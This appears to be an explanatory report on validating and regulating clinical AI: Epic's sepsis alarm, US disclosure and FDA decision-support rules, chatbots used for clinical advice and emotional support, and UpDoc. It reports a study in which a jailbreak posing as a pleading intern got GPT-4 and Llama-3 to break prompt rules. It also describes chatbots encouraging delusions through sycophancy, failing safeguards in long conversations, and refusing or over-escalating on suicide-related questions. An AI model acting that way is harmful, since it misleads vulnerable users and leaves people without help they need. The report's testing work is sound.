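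| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site. It also performed much better than the old one when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians recognised the sepsis, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. The study can't show how much the local tuning contributed, because no site ran the new model without it.

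A hospital should not copy its alarm cut-off from another hospital. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's cut-off of 37, and Emory would have had far more false alarms at Michigan's cut-off of 14. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but an alarm there was still less likely to be right than one in Oregon, where sepsis was three times as common.

The last row is easy to overlook. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

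The number of alarms is still a serious problem. Those percentages count each visit once, but staff see alerts one at a time and want to know whether to act now. If each alert is counted separately, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total but doesn't make any single alert more accurate.

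### How many hospitals check

Local validation means testing a system on the data and in the conditions of the place that will use it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports how common it is, based on a 2023 survey that 2,425 hospitals answered, according to the University of Minnesota. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from their health records supplier. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias.

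The hospitals reported this themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything from a careful trial to a brief look at the data. Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to check. This pattern is bad for safety because hospitals that buy a model built elsewhere have the most reason to test it.

The federal health-technology office reported more recently that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier (ASTP, 2025). Most of these hospitals evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after introduction, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Three-quarters reported that several bodies shared responsibility for evaluation. That may bring in useful expertise, but it can also leave nobody clearly in charge of switching a model off.

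### The disclosure rule and its repeal

To test a model, a hospital needs to know what its maker built it for. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024) gave hospitals a right to that information through HTI-1, a rule under its certification programme. The rule reached most suppliers because hospitals need certified record software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

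From January 2025, suppliers of certified software that came with a predictive tool had to let users see 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a physician's commentary, lists among them the tool's intended use and population, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plan for maintaining it. Suppliers also had to disclose known risks and inappropriate uses, Healthcare Dive reported when ONC finalised the rule. A children's hospital could therefore have looked up whether a model's maker intended it only for adults.

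ONC has now repealed the duty to provide these disclosures, often called "model cards", along with a requirement that suppliers manage the risks of their predictive tools. Its new rule, HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). ONC had proposed cutting 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that it settled on cutting 14.

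ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Clinicians probably did rarely open the cards, but some commenters pointed out that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. Leaving safety to the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule also creates a gap, because many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

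Still, disclosure would not have been enough in the case of the sepsis model. Epic already had an information sheet, and the AUC on it was far higher than the one Michigan measured. A hospital that knew the details behind that number, such as Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis and of antibiotics as an input, would have had good reason to test the model before trusting it. After 28 December, hospitals will have to demand those details in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for them again with every update.

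### A workable local test

The best way to begin is a silent trial, in which the model scores real patients but nobody treating them sees the scores. Dutta and colleagues ran one at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. They trained the second version of Epic's model on about 250,000 earlier visits, then used it to score adult patients across 198,494 visits from March to August 2024.

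The hospital has to choose its definition of sepsis before it sees any results, because otherwise it could pick the definition that gives the higher AUC. At Mass General Brigham, 5,832 visits involved sepsis under a definition common in research, and 2,366 did under one based on Medicare's quality measure. The AUC was 0.89 under the first definition and 0.94 under the second.

The trial also has to run long enough to include enough patients with sepsis. Estimating a sensitivity of around 60% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 92 of them (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1²). If 3% of visits involve sepsis, that means about 3,100 visits, which a large hospital might see in a few weeks. But the two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham trial had only 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, so either one would need most of a year. Small hospitals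 could pool their data with similar ones, or make the supplier pay for a longer trial.

Although the trial was huge, only one of the 1,397 patients admitted through obstetrics had sepsis under the research definition, so the trial gave almost no evidence on whether the alarm works for this group. The hospital should keep its existing checks for these patients and not take the absence of an alarm as reassurance.

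Next, the hospital sets a cut-off according to how many alerts its staff can handle. In the trial, a cut-off of 9 caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all visits, and 11% of the flagged visits were sepsis cases. At a hospital with 100 visits a day, about 21 patients would be flagged, and two or three of them would have sepsis. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check each flagged patient, the checks would take three and a half hours a day. Some hospitals would readily accept that workload, but one that is short of nurses might choose a higher cut-off and accept more missed cases.

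The hospital can also limit where it uses the alarm. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. It would be reasonable to switch the alarm on only in the emergency department.

Once staff can see the alerts, accuracy becomes harder to measure. Under the research definition, an infection counts as suspected when a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. If a false alarm prompts a doctor to order both, the patient may be recorded as a sepsis case that the model predicted correctly. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledged that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates at their sites did not change after the switch to the new model. A hospital can guard against this by having doctors who cannot see the alerts review a random sample of charts, including those of patients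 who never set off the alarm.

It should also track whether patients do better, by measuring how soon those with sepsis get antibiotics, how many others get antibiotics they did not need, and how many die. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that alerts from Epic's model improved outcomes, in which the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alerts. They warned that staff may also have started recognizing more mild cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. Introducing the alarm ward by ward in random order would give a fairer comparison.

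Finally, before the alarm goes live, the hospital needs a written rule for when to suspend it. Suppose that 20% of alarms were right in the silent trial, and that staff would consider the system a waste of time at 10%. The hospital could review every batch of 200 alarms and suspend the system if 25 or fewer were right. For each batch, this rule has less than a 1% chance of suspending a system that is still right 20% of the time, and about a 90% chance of suspending one that has fallen to 10%. The hospital needs a similar limit on missed cases, because a model that rarely raises an alarm could pass this test.

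A named doctor should have the authority to apply the rule without asking the supplier or waiting for a committee. The four health systems in the 2026 study could not run both versions silently side by side because they depended on the alarm for patient care. A hospital that depends on its alarm in this way will find it hard to switch off, even if the alarm is bad. Nurses should therefore keep practising the bedside checks that the alarm was meant to improve on, so that staff can go back to them.

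## General-purpose chatbots used for clinical decisions

Doctors can also get advice from general-purpose chatbots, which, unlike Epic's sepsis alarm, were not built for medical use. A doctor can describe a patient, ask which antibiotic to give, and get an answer within seconds. Most companies that make these chatbots warn users not to rely on them for medical advice.

In the US, that warning has legal consequences because the FDA regulates software as a medical device only if it has a medical intended use, which depends largely on what the maker claims. A general chatbot can therefore influence a prescription without any of the testing that the FDA might require of a product sold for that purpose.

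### What counts as evidence of intent

US law defines a device as something intended for use in diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. The relevant intent is that of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling, usually the maker. The current regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), calls this "objective intent". FDA can infer it from labels, advertisements and other statements, the product's design, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

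Some commenters wanted FDA to consider only promotional claims when deciding a product's intended use. The agency refused in its *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021) because companies could then hide their real intent by making no claims or false ones. It cited a case in which sellers labelled cocaine substitutes as incense and "not for drug use", and a court treated them as drugs anyway. In another case, people sold balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert. The court observed that they didn't need a label because buyers knew from the setting what the gas was for.

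A disclaimer therefore protects a chatbot company less than it appears to. If the company's advertisement showed a doctor using the chatbot to choose a drug, FDA could treat the advertisement as better evidence of intended use than the disclaimer, much as the European Commission would under its draft guidelines.

The outcome is less clear when a company does not advertise its chatbot for medical use but knows that doctors use it this way. Under the regulation, the company's knowledge of that use may be evidence of intent. FDA cannot rely "solely" on a firm's knowledge of what health care providers do, but this limit applies only to devices that FDA has already authorised or exempted from review. A general chatbot is neither, so its maker does not get that protection.

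There is a good argument against calling every chatbot a medical device. The products in those court cases had few other plausible uses, whereas a general chatbot has many. Knowing that doctors rely on a product also seems insufficient to make it a device, since the publisher of a medical textbook knows this too. The law firm Sidley (2021) complained that the revised regulation had replaced a standard based mainly on claims with a "potentially standardless concept".

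In practice, whether FDA regulates a chatbot still depends mostly on what its maker claims it is for. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) explained in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* that FDA does not regulate most language models because their makers disclaim medical use. That position is harder to defend when a company sells a chatbot specifically for health. Martin and Peile (2026) argued that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions, is an unregulated device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms.

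A distributor or seller can also create a new intended use for someone else's product, and the regulation then requires it to supply labelling for that use. A start-up that sells a general model as an app for choosing antibiotics would be responsible for that use. But a hospital that only lets its doctors consult a chatbot is not a distributor or seller. Under the EU's AI Act, however, a deployer can become the provider by adopting a new use.

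### The exemption for decision support

Even software with a medical purpose can escape device regulation. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software functions that support clinical decisions, provided they meet four criteria, which FDA interprets in its guidance on decision support:

1. The function does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
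2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A software function must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, and each criterion depends on what the maker intends. Software that advises patients fails the third criterion, so a chatbot intended to tell patients whether they need a hospital is a device, although FDA does not regulate some low-risk patient software under other policies. Software intended to read scans fails the first criterion.

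FDA also considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, gives the example of software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. The Epic Sepsis Model closely fits that description.

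The exemption is reasonable for a tool that works like a textbook, showing a doctor the relevant guideline and how it applies to the patient. But it relies on the doctor checking, and FDA acknowledges automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated suggestions too much.

### Two models told to obey the criteria

Weissman and colleagues tested whether a prompt could keep a general model within the exemption. They used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 from May and October 2024.

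The prompt described each model as a decision support tool used in a doctor's office and not authorised by FDA as a device. The model could support a health care professional but not replace or direct the professional's judgement. Giving a specific diagnosis or treatment would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care for an imaginary patient. Next they described one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or opioid overdose. Finally they tried a jailbreak, a message meant to get a model to break its rules, in which the user claimed to be an intern who didn't know what to do and pleaded for help. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, which gave 25 answers per model for each kind of request. They repeated the whole test with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from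 FDA guidance.

The table shows the share of final answers that were "device-like", meaning they fell outside the exemption as the prompt described it:

| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

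Llama-3 started to give device-like advice in four of its preventive-care answers under the shorter prompt, but then replaced the text with an apology.

These percentages are rough. Llama-3's 52% is 13 answers out of 25, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 72% if the answers were independent. The uncertainty is larger than that because the researchers ran each emergency five times, so the answers were not fully independent. GPT-4 broke the rules in all 25 emergency answers, but by the 3/n rule it might still obey them up to 12% of the time.

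It is also unclear whether the examples helped. After the intern's plea, they seem to have made GPT-4 slightly more obedient and Llama-3 much less obedient. But the earlier *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) covered only the May versions and the shorter prompt, so the researchers probably tried the examples on the October versions. If so, changes to the models could explain some of the difference.

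A device-like answer can be good. When someone has stopped breathing after an opioid overdose, the right advice is to call an ambulance and give naloxone, which reverses the overdose. GPT-4 broke its instructions by giving that advice. If a model had obeyed them by listing considerations for a professional to weigh, the person could have died.

The researchers judged all the models' suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to accept, because the answers they selected include Llama-3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding. The study was designed to measure compliance, and measuring safety would require a separate test with agreed correct answers.

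These answers did not turn the models into medical devices, because the legal test depends on what the maker intended. The finding matters most to a company that wants to sell a chatbot to hospitals as exempt software. Such a company would be unwise to rely on a prompt alone to keep its product within the exemption.

### What doctors and patients do now

GPT-4 and Llama-3 are several generations old, so these rates are not a reliable guide to current chatbots. The practice the study simulated has become more common, however. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* describes health care providers increasingly adopting language models for clinical decisions. Patients do the same despite the disclaimers, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review.

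Recent performance tests have mostly covered narrow tasks. In *Assessing the clinical applicability of large language models for microwave ablation guidance*, Sedaghat, Kauczor and colleagues asked several models about microwave ablation, a procedure that destroys tumours with heat. All the models showed strong potential as advisers and ChatGPT scored highest, but the results varied by model and by who marked the answers.

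*Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy* tested general models on children's heart traces, a task that would fail the first criterion. The models occasionally gave confident but wrong answers, and the researchers concluded that the evidence did not support routine use without validation and supervision. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked the US government's chatbot 37 questions of the kind patients ask, on subjects such as autism and vaccines. It answered some correctly and others incorrectly.

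None of these results gives an error rate for ordinary clinical use. Doctors are most likely to consult a chatbot when they are unsure, so their questions will be harder than a random sample of cases. They may also leave out a detail because they don't realise it matters. A better trial would give doctors difficult cases, let half the doctors use a chatbot, and compare their final decisions. It would also count the chatbot's errors that doctors caught and the good decisions they abandoned because the chatbot disagreed.

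### The guidance of January 2026

FDA revised its decision-support guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Congress wrote the four criteria, so FDA could change only how it interprets and enforces them.

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. FDA still considers that a function fails the third criterion if it gives a specific output or directive instead of options. But the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, and FDA could resume enforcement without asking Congress.

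FDA also stopped considering urgency under the third criterion and now considers it only under the fourth. This may look like tidying up, but it limits the new policy. Because the policy forgives only a failure of the third criterion, it does not cover software for decisions too urgent to review. FDA's examples show where the line falls:

| FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA still regulates the software |
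|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
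| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses laboratory signals to diagnose the infection |

The last pair differs in the type of data, not in urgency. FDA has not set a time limit, and an official at the March briefing said a prediction of harm within 24 hours does not always fail the fourth criterion. A developer of a tool for patients who may deteriorate overnight would still have to ask the agency whether it meets that criterion.

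Some lawyers saw the changes as modest and useful, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called them incremental. Covington (2026) recounts that critics of the previous version (2022) had argued that it imposed conditions that were not in the statute and held back innovation. The critics had a point about single recommendations, because if a patient has only one sensible treatment, software that adds a worse one to satisfy a legal test is giving worse advice.

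Others saw the change as deregulation. National Law Review (2026) noted that FDA had not sought public comment and linked the change to the Trump administration's promise to deregulate AI. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reported that FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January. The decision-support guidance that FDA reissued three weeks later still cites the withdrawn document as an existing policy.

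The policy weakens oversight in one important way, because somebody has to decide that only one option is appropriate. FDA's examples include software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If such a program tells a doctor that a patient's chest pain is a strained muscle, it may be giving only one diagnosis because it missed signs of heart disease. Only testing can show how often that happens, and the new policy doesn't require the maker to submit any tests. FDA could fix much of this by asking makers who rely on the policy to publish how often their single recommendations were right.

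### What remains open on generative AI

The January guidance does not make clear how a language model would meet the fourth criterion. When someone asked about this at the briefing, the official replied that a model may meet it if the model sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

The FDA recommends describing the intended users and patients, the data behind the software and the validation results, including any groups for whom performance is untested. The maker of an antibiotic tool could do this, but the maker of a general chatbot could not do it for every question a doctor might ask.

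A chatbot can explain each answer and cite a guideline that the doctor can read. But the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and a persuasive one may make doctors less likely to check. Testing could show whether doctors catch a particular product's mistakes, for example by planting errors in some recommendations and counting how many doctors notice. FDA might ask for usability tests but has no specific recommendations on what they should show.

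On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It has less standing than draft guidance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counted 26 questions in the discussion paper, including some on testing a model's competencies before release, monitoring it afterwards, and AI agents.

Covington (2026) describes the idea of judging a function's risk by how directive or autonomous it is and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. This suits chatbots better than the four criteria do, because the same model can explain a blood test to one doctor and order a drug for another. But FDA would still need a way to find out which of these functions people use.

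Another idea is for the developer of a general model to give FDA a file of information that makers of medical products could rely on. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective. This could narrow the knowledge gap between provider and deployer, but only for companies that seek authorisation.

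Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA received hundreds of comments. According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, groups representing health care providers wanted tech companies to be responsible for the safety of these devices because, they argued, the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument is persuasive when a company sells a product for clinical use, but much less so when a doctor has chosen a general chatbot against its maker's advice.

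### UpDoc and the authorised route

UpDoc, a program that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, is an example of a conversational system used in medicine with FDA's permission. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) records that the agency received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the product on 23 December. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026), the company announced the clearance in June 2026 and described UpDoc as the first medical device software to use patient-facing language models.

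That description comes from the company. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* refers to a "Conversation Service", which talks to patients, and a separate "Clinical Service", but never uses the term "language model".

*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by the consultancy Innolitics, describes UpDoc as a medical protocol with "conversation on the outside." A health care provider first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose, the target blood sugar, and what to do if the patient's blood sugar goes too high or too low. Patients then report their readings, meals and symptoms by voice, text or manual entry. The program calculates each instruction from the provider's settings.

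This is a good design because testers can check the dose calculation exhaustively, which they cannot do with a free conversation. The same inputs always give the same dose. The program also has a clear intended purpose, with named users and a stated exclusion for patients with type 1 diabetes.

A correct calculation can still start from a wrong number. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the conversational part records 150, the program may recommend too much insulin. The doctor's maximum dose limits the damage but may not prevent it.

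FDA's summary gives no error rate for the conversational part and marks clinical studies "Not applicable". FDA cleared the device through a 510(k), which requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case the d-Nav insulin system. UpDoc did submit software tests and studies in which patients and providers carried out the critical tasks. FDA accepted this evidence, which is more than the maker of a general chatbot has to produce but much less than a drug company would need for a new insulin.

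### Updates, injury reports and recalls

Software changes often, and a significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new application. A maker can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

UpDoc's plan has six categories, although FDA's summary describes only five:

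- new default values or clinical definitions, such as the maximum dose a provider can set
- new insulin products
- new dosing features, such as adjustments for carbohydrates in a meal
- changes to the interface, including other languages
- new ways of entering data

Each change must keep the dosing logic predictable and pass all the automated tests. Data from a new source must match manually entered data, with "zero tolerance for deviation".

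Zero errors is the right standard for importing readings from a glucose meter, but for speech it is only a goal, because no number of error-free test conversations can prove that the error rate is zero. Adding Spanish or Mandarin also brings in a new population of patients, though the plan treats it as an improvement to the interface. UpDoc should retest the conversational part with native speakers, including older people and people with strong regional accents.

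A company that makes a general-purpose chatbot could hardly write such a plan, because the company may replace the whole model at once, and without a defined medical use there is no fixed set of tests for the new model to pass.

Manufacturers and hospitals also have duties after an authorised device is released. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell FDA after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must report such deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and such injuries to the manufacturer. If a device is unsafe, the company usually recalls it voluntarily, which for software may mean issuing a correction. FDA can order a recall when serious harm or death is reasonably likely.

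These duties do not apply to a general chatbot that is not a device. If it recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse notices, its maker has no duty under device law to report the error or look for others like it. The January policy on single recommendations creates a similar gap, because FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, including injury reporting, for that software.

### How far the comparison with off-label drugs holds

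Doctors have long used authorised medical products for purposes the authorisation does not cover, such as giving a drug to children when the FDA approved it only for adults. This is called off-label use. Doctors may do it if they judge it right for the patient, but the manufacturer may not promote the product for that use. The Washington Legal Foundation (2022), an advocacy group, explains that US law generally prohibits selling a drug or device without approved labelling for all its intended uses.

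This freedom benefits patients with rare conditions, who cannot always wait for a company to apply for a new use, which it may never do. FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017) defended the system by arguing that FDA's reviews are thorough but slow, and that not every use needs one. Doctors and insurers act as a check instead, because they can insist on an approved use before adopting or paying for a product.

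The off-label analogy fits chatbots best when a company promotes them for medical use. A company that showed doctors how to diagnose patients with its chatbot would be creating evidence that the chatbot's intended use is medical. The analogy also fits when an authorised system gives advice outside its intended purpose. If a patient asked UpDoc about chest pain and it suggested a treatment, the advice would be "off label", as Weissman and colleagues use the phrase.

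The comparison with off-label prescribing is weak for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no authorised medical use to depart from. Before a doctor prescribes a drug off-label, its maker has shown that it works for at least one condition and has established its common side effects and a safe range of doses. Some of that knowledge still applies to the off-label use. A chatbot's maker need not have established anything comparable.

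Evidence about a drug also lasts, because the tablet a doctor prescribes next year will contain the same molecule. A chatbot may give two doctors different answers to the same question on the same day, and its maker may replace the model before anyone has published a study of it. Other checks are also weaker for chatbots. Patients need a doctor to obtain a prescription drug but can consult a chatbot alone, and because the advice is free, insurers can't limit its use by refusing to pay.

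The doctor's freedom to depart from the label should therefore not extend automatically to chatbots. A hospital that wants its doctors to use a chatbot to choose antibiotics should treat this as a separate intended use and test the chatbot for it. The hospital could give the chatbot 300 difficult past cases and have infection specialists mark the answers without knowing whether each came from the chatbot or a doctor. If the specialists found no dangerous answers from the chatbot, the 3/n rule would put its rate of dangerous answers below about 1% for cases like these. The hospital should buy a version that does not change without notice, and repeat the test whenever the company changes the model.

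## General-purpose chatbots used for emotional support

People also turn to general-purpose chatbots for comfort or for advice about their mental health. A hospital that lets its doctors consult a chatbot can test it first and appoint someone with the authority to stop its use, but no organisation does this for a person who starts telling ChatGPT about a divorce. The deployer's duties in the EU AI Act do not cover personal use either. The provider is therefore the only party that can both test the chatbot for this use and monitor it.

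A person's reason for using a chatbot can change gradually. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a suit by the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork and photo captions. According to the complaint, the conversations later turned to philosophy and then to suicidal thoughts, and he died by suicide in April 2026. These are allegations, but the sequence is plausible, and no one chose a mental health product at any stage of it.

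### How common the use is

*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, November 2026) describes a study of adults who use generative AI. Nearly a third had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among those in severe psychological distress, almost half had, so the people a bad answer could hurt most are also more likely than other users to seek this kind of help.

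Younger people use chatbots for emotional support more often. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a RAND survey in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of those who had asked had told nobody. RAND surveyed 1,009 people in November 2025, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots for* (2026), so the margin of error is at least 2.4 percentage points. The researchers warned that users may view the advice favourably because chatbots tend to flatter them.

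Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that in February, 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those 65 and older. Pew counted all adults, including those who never use a chatbot, while the study Gawel described counted only AI users and included a wider range of help.

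### What tests of general chatbots have found

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) compared language models with the standards that medical institutions set for therapists. In one experiment, they described a person with a condition such as depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, then asked the models questions that psychologists use to measure stigma, such as whether they would work closely with that person. The answers showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression.

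In another experiment, the researchers gave the models part of a therapy transcript followed by a new message from someone with signs of delusions, suicidal thoughts or another serious condition. In one message, the person mentions losing a job and then asks a factual question whose answer could help in a suicide attempt. A good reply addresses the danger without answering the question. Human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, markedly more often than the models. Some of the models' replies encouraged delusional thinking, which Moore and colleagues thought was probably due to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Larger and newer models had the same problems.

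The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes how Ryan McBain and others tested chatbots for consistency. Experts sorted 30 questions related to suicide by level of risk, and the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 answers. ChatGPT and Claude always answered very low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined to answer very high-risk ones. For questions between these extremes, the chatbots did not reliably distinguish the more dangerous from the less dangerous. Such a chatbot may refuse to tell someone how to support a suicidal friend, or may answer a question from someone it should have steered towards help.

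Repeating a question is a good way to catch occasional unsafe answers from a model that is usually safe. But by the 3/n rule, 100 safe answers are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% on that question, and repeating the 30 questions doesn't show how the model handles others.

Other studies in the review found that chatbots both underestimated and overestimated risk. When researchers described veterans to ChatGPT and Gemini, the models underestimated the risk in the most acute cases and overestimated it in the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran. An unnecessary admission can do harm by frightening someone out of asking for help again.

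*Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge replies to people expressing suicidal thoughts. According to *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, the models rated replies in 24 hypothetical scenarios. A lower score meant closer agreement with expert suicidologists. Claude scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals. ChatGPT scored 45.7, about the same as counsellors with a master's degree, and Gemini scored 54.5, close to untrained school staff. All three rated the replies as more appropriate than the experts did, so a company that uses a model to grade its chatbot's answers should check that the grader is not too lenient.

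### Long conversations

All these models have since been replaced, so their error rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. The tests also don't cover prolonged use, though a person in distress may exchange hundreds of messages with a chatbot over weeks. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that in a long conversation, ChatGPT might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

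Part of the problem is that the chance of an unsafe reply grows as a conversation gets longer. If each reply in a risky conversation has a 1% chance of being unsafe, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 18% over 20 replies and 63% over 100. Actual failures are not independent, because each reply depends on the conversation so far. Once the model has treated a delusion as true, it may keep doing so.

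OpenAI later built a test from long conversations that it had selected as likely to cause failures. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models were more than 95% reliable on this test, but did not define reliability. If 95% of whole conversations had no unsafe replies, that is a good result on hard cases. But if 95% of individual replies were safe, a conversation with 20 risky replies would have about a 64% chance of containing a failure, assuming failures are independent.

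### A trial of a purpose-built chatbot

The best evidence that a generative chatbot can help people with mental health problems comes from a randomised trial of Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built for that purpose. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025, NEJM AI) recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

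After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting group, on a scale from 0 to 27. Anxiety symptoms and concerns about eating and weight also improved more with Therabot.

The result is encouraging, but people in the control group were on a waiting list and knew they were getting no treatment. The trial therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from Therabot's advice and how much from having something to talk to every day. It also did not compare Therabot with a therapist or with ChatGPT.

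The researchers had also trained Therabot on dialogues written for therapy, and staff monitored the conversations. Staff intervened 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate answer, or one correction for every eight people who used it. General chatbots have no comparable staff, so the trial is evidence for a supervised product with a defined purpose. It is not evidence that general chatbots are safe for the same people.

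### How OpenAI measured distress among its users

A provider can find out about an unplanned use by looking for it in the conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI published the results of doing so. The company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what a sensitive conversation looks like and how ChatGPT should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then estimated how often such conversations occurred:

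| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. In the first row, the user figure includes only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

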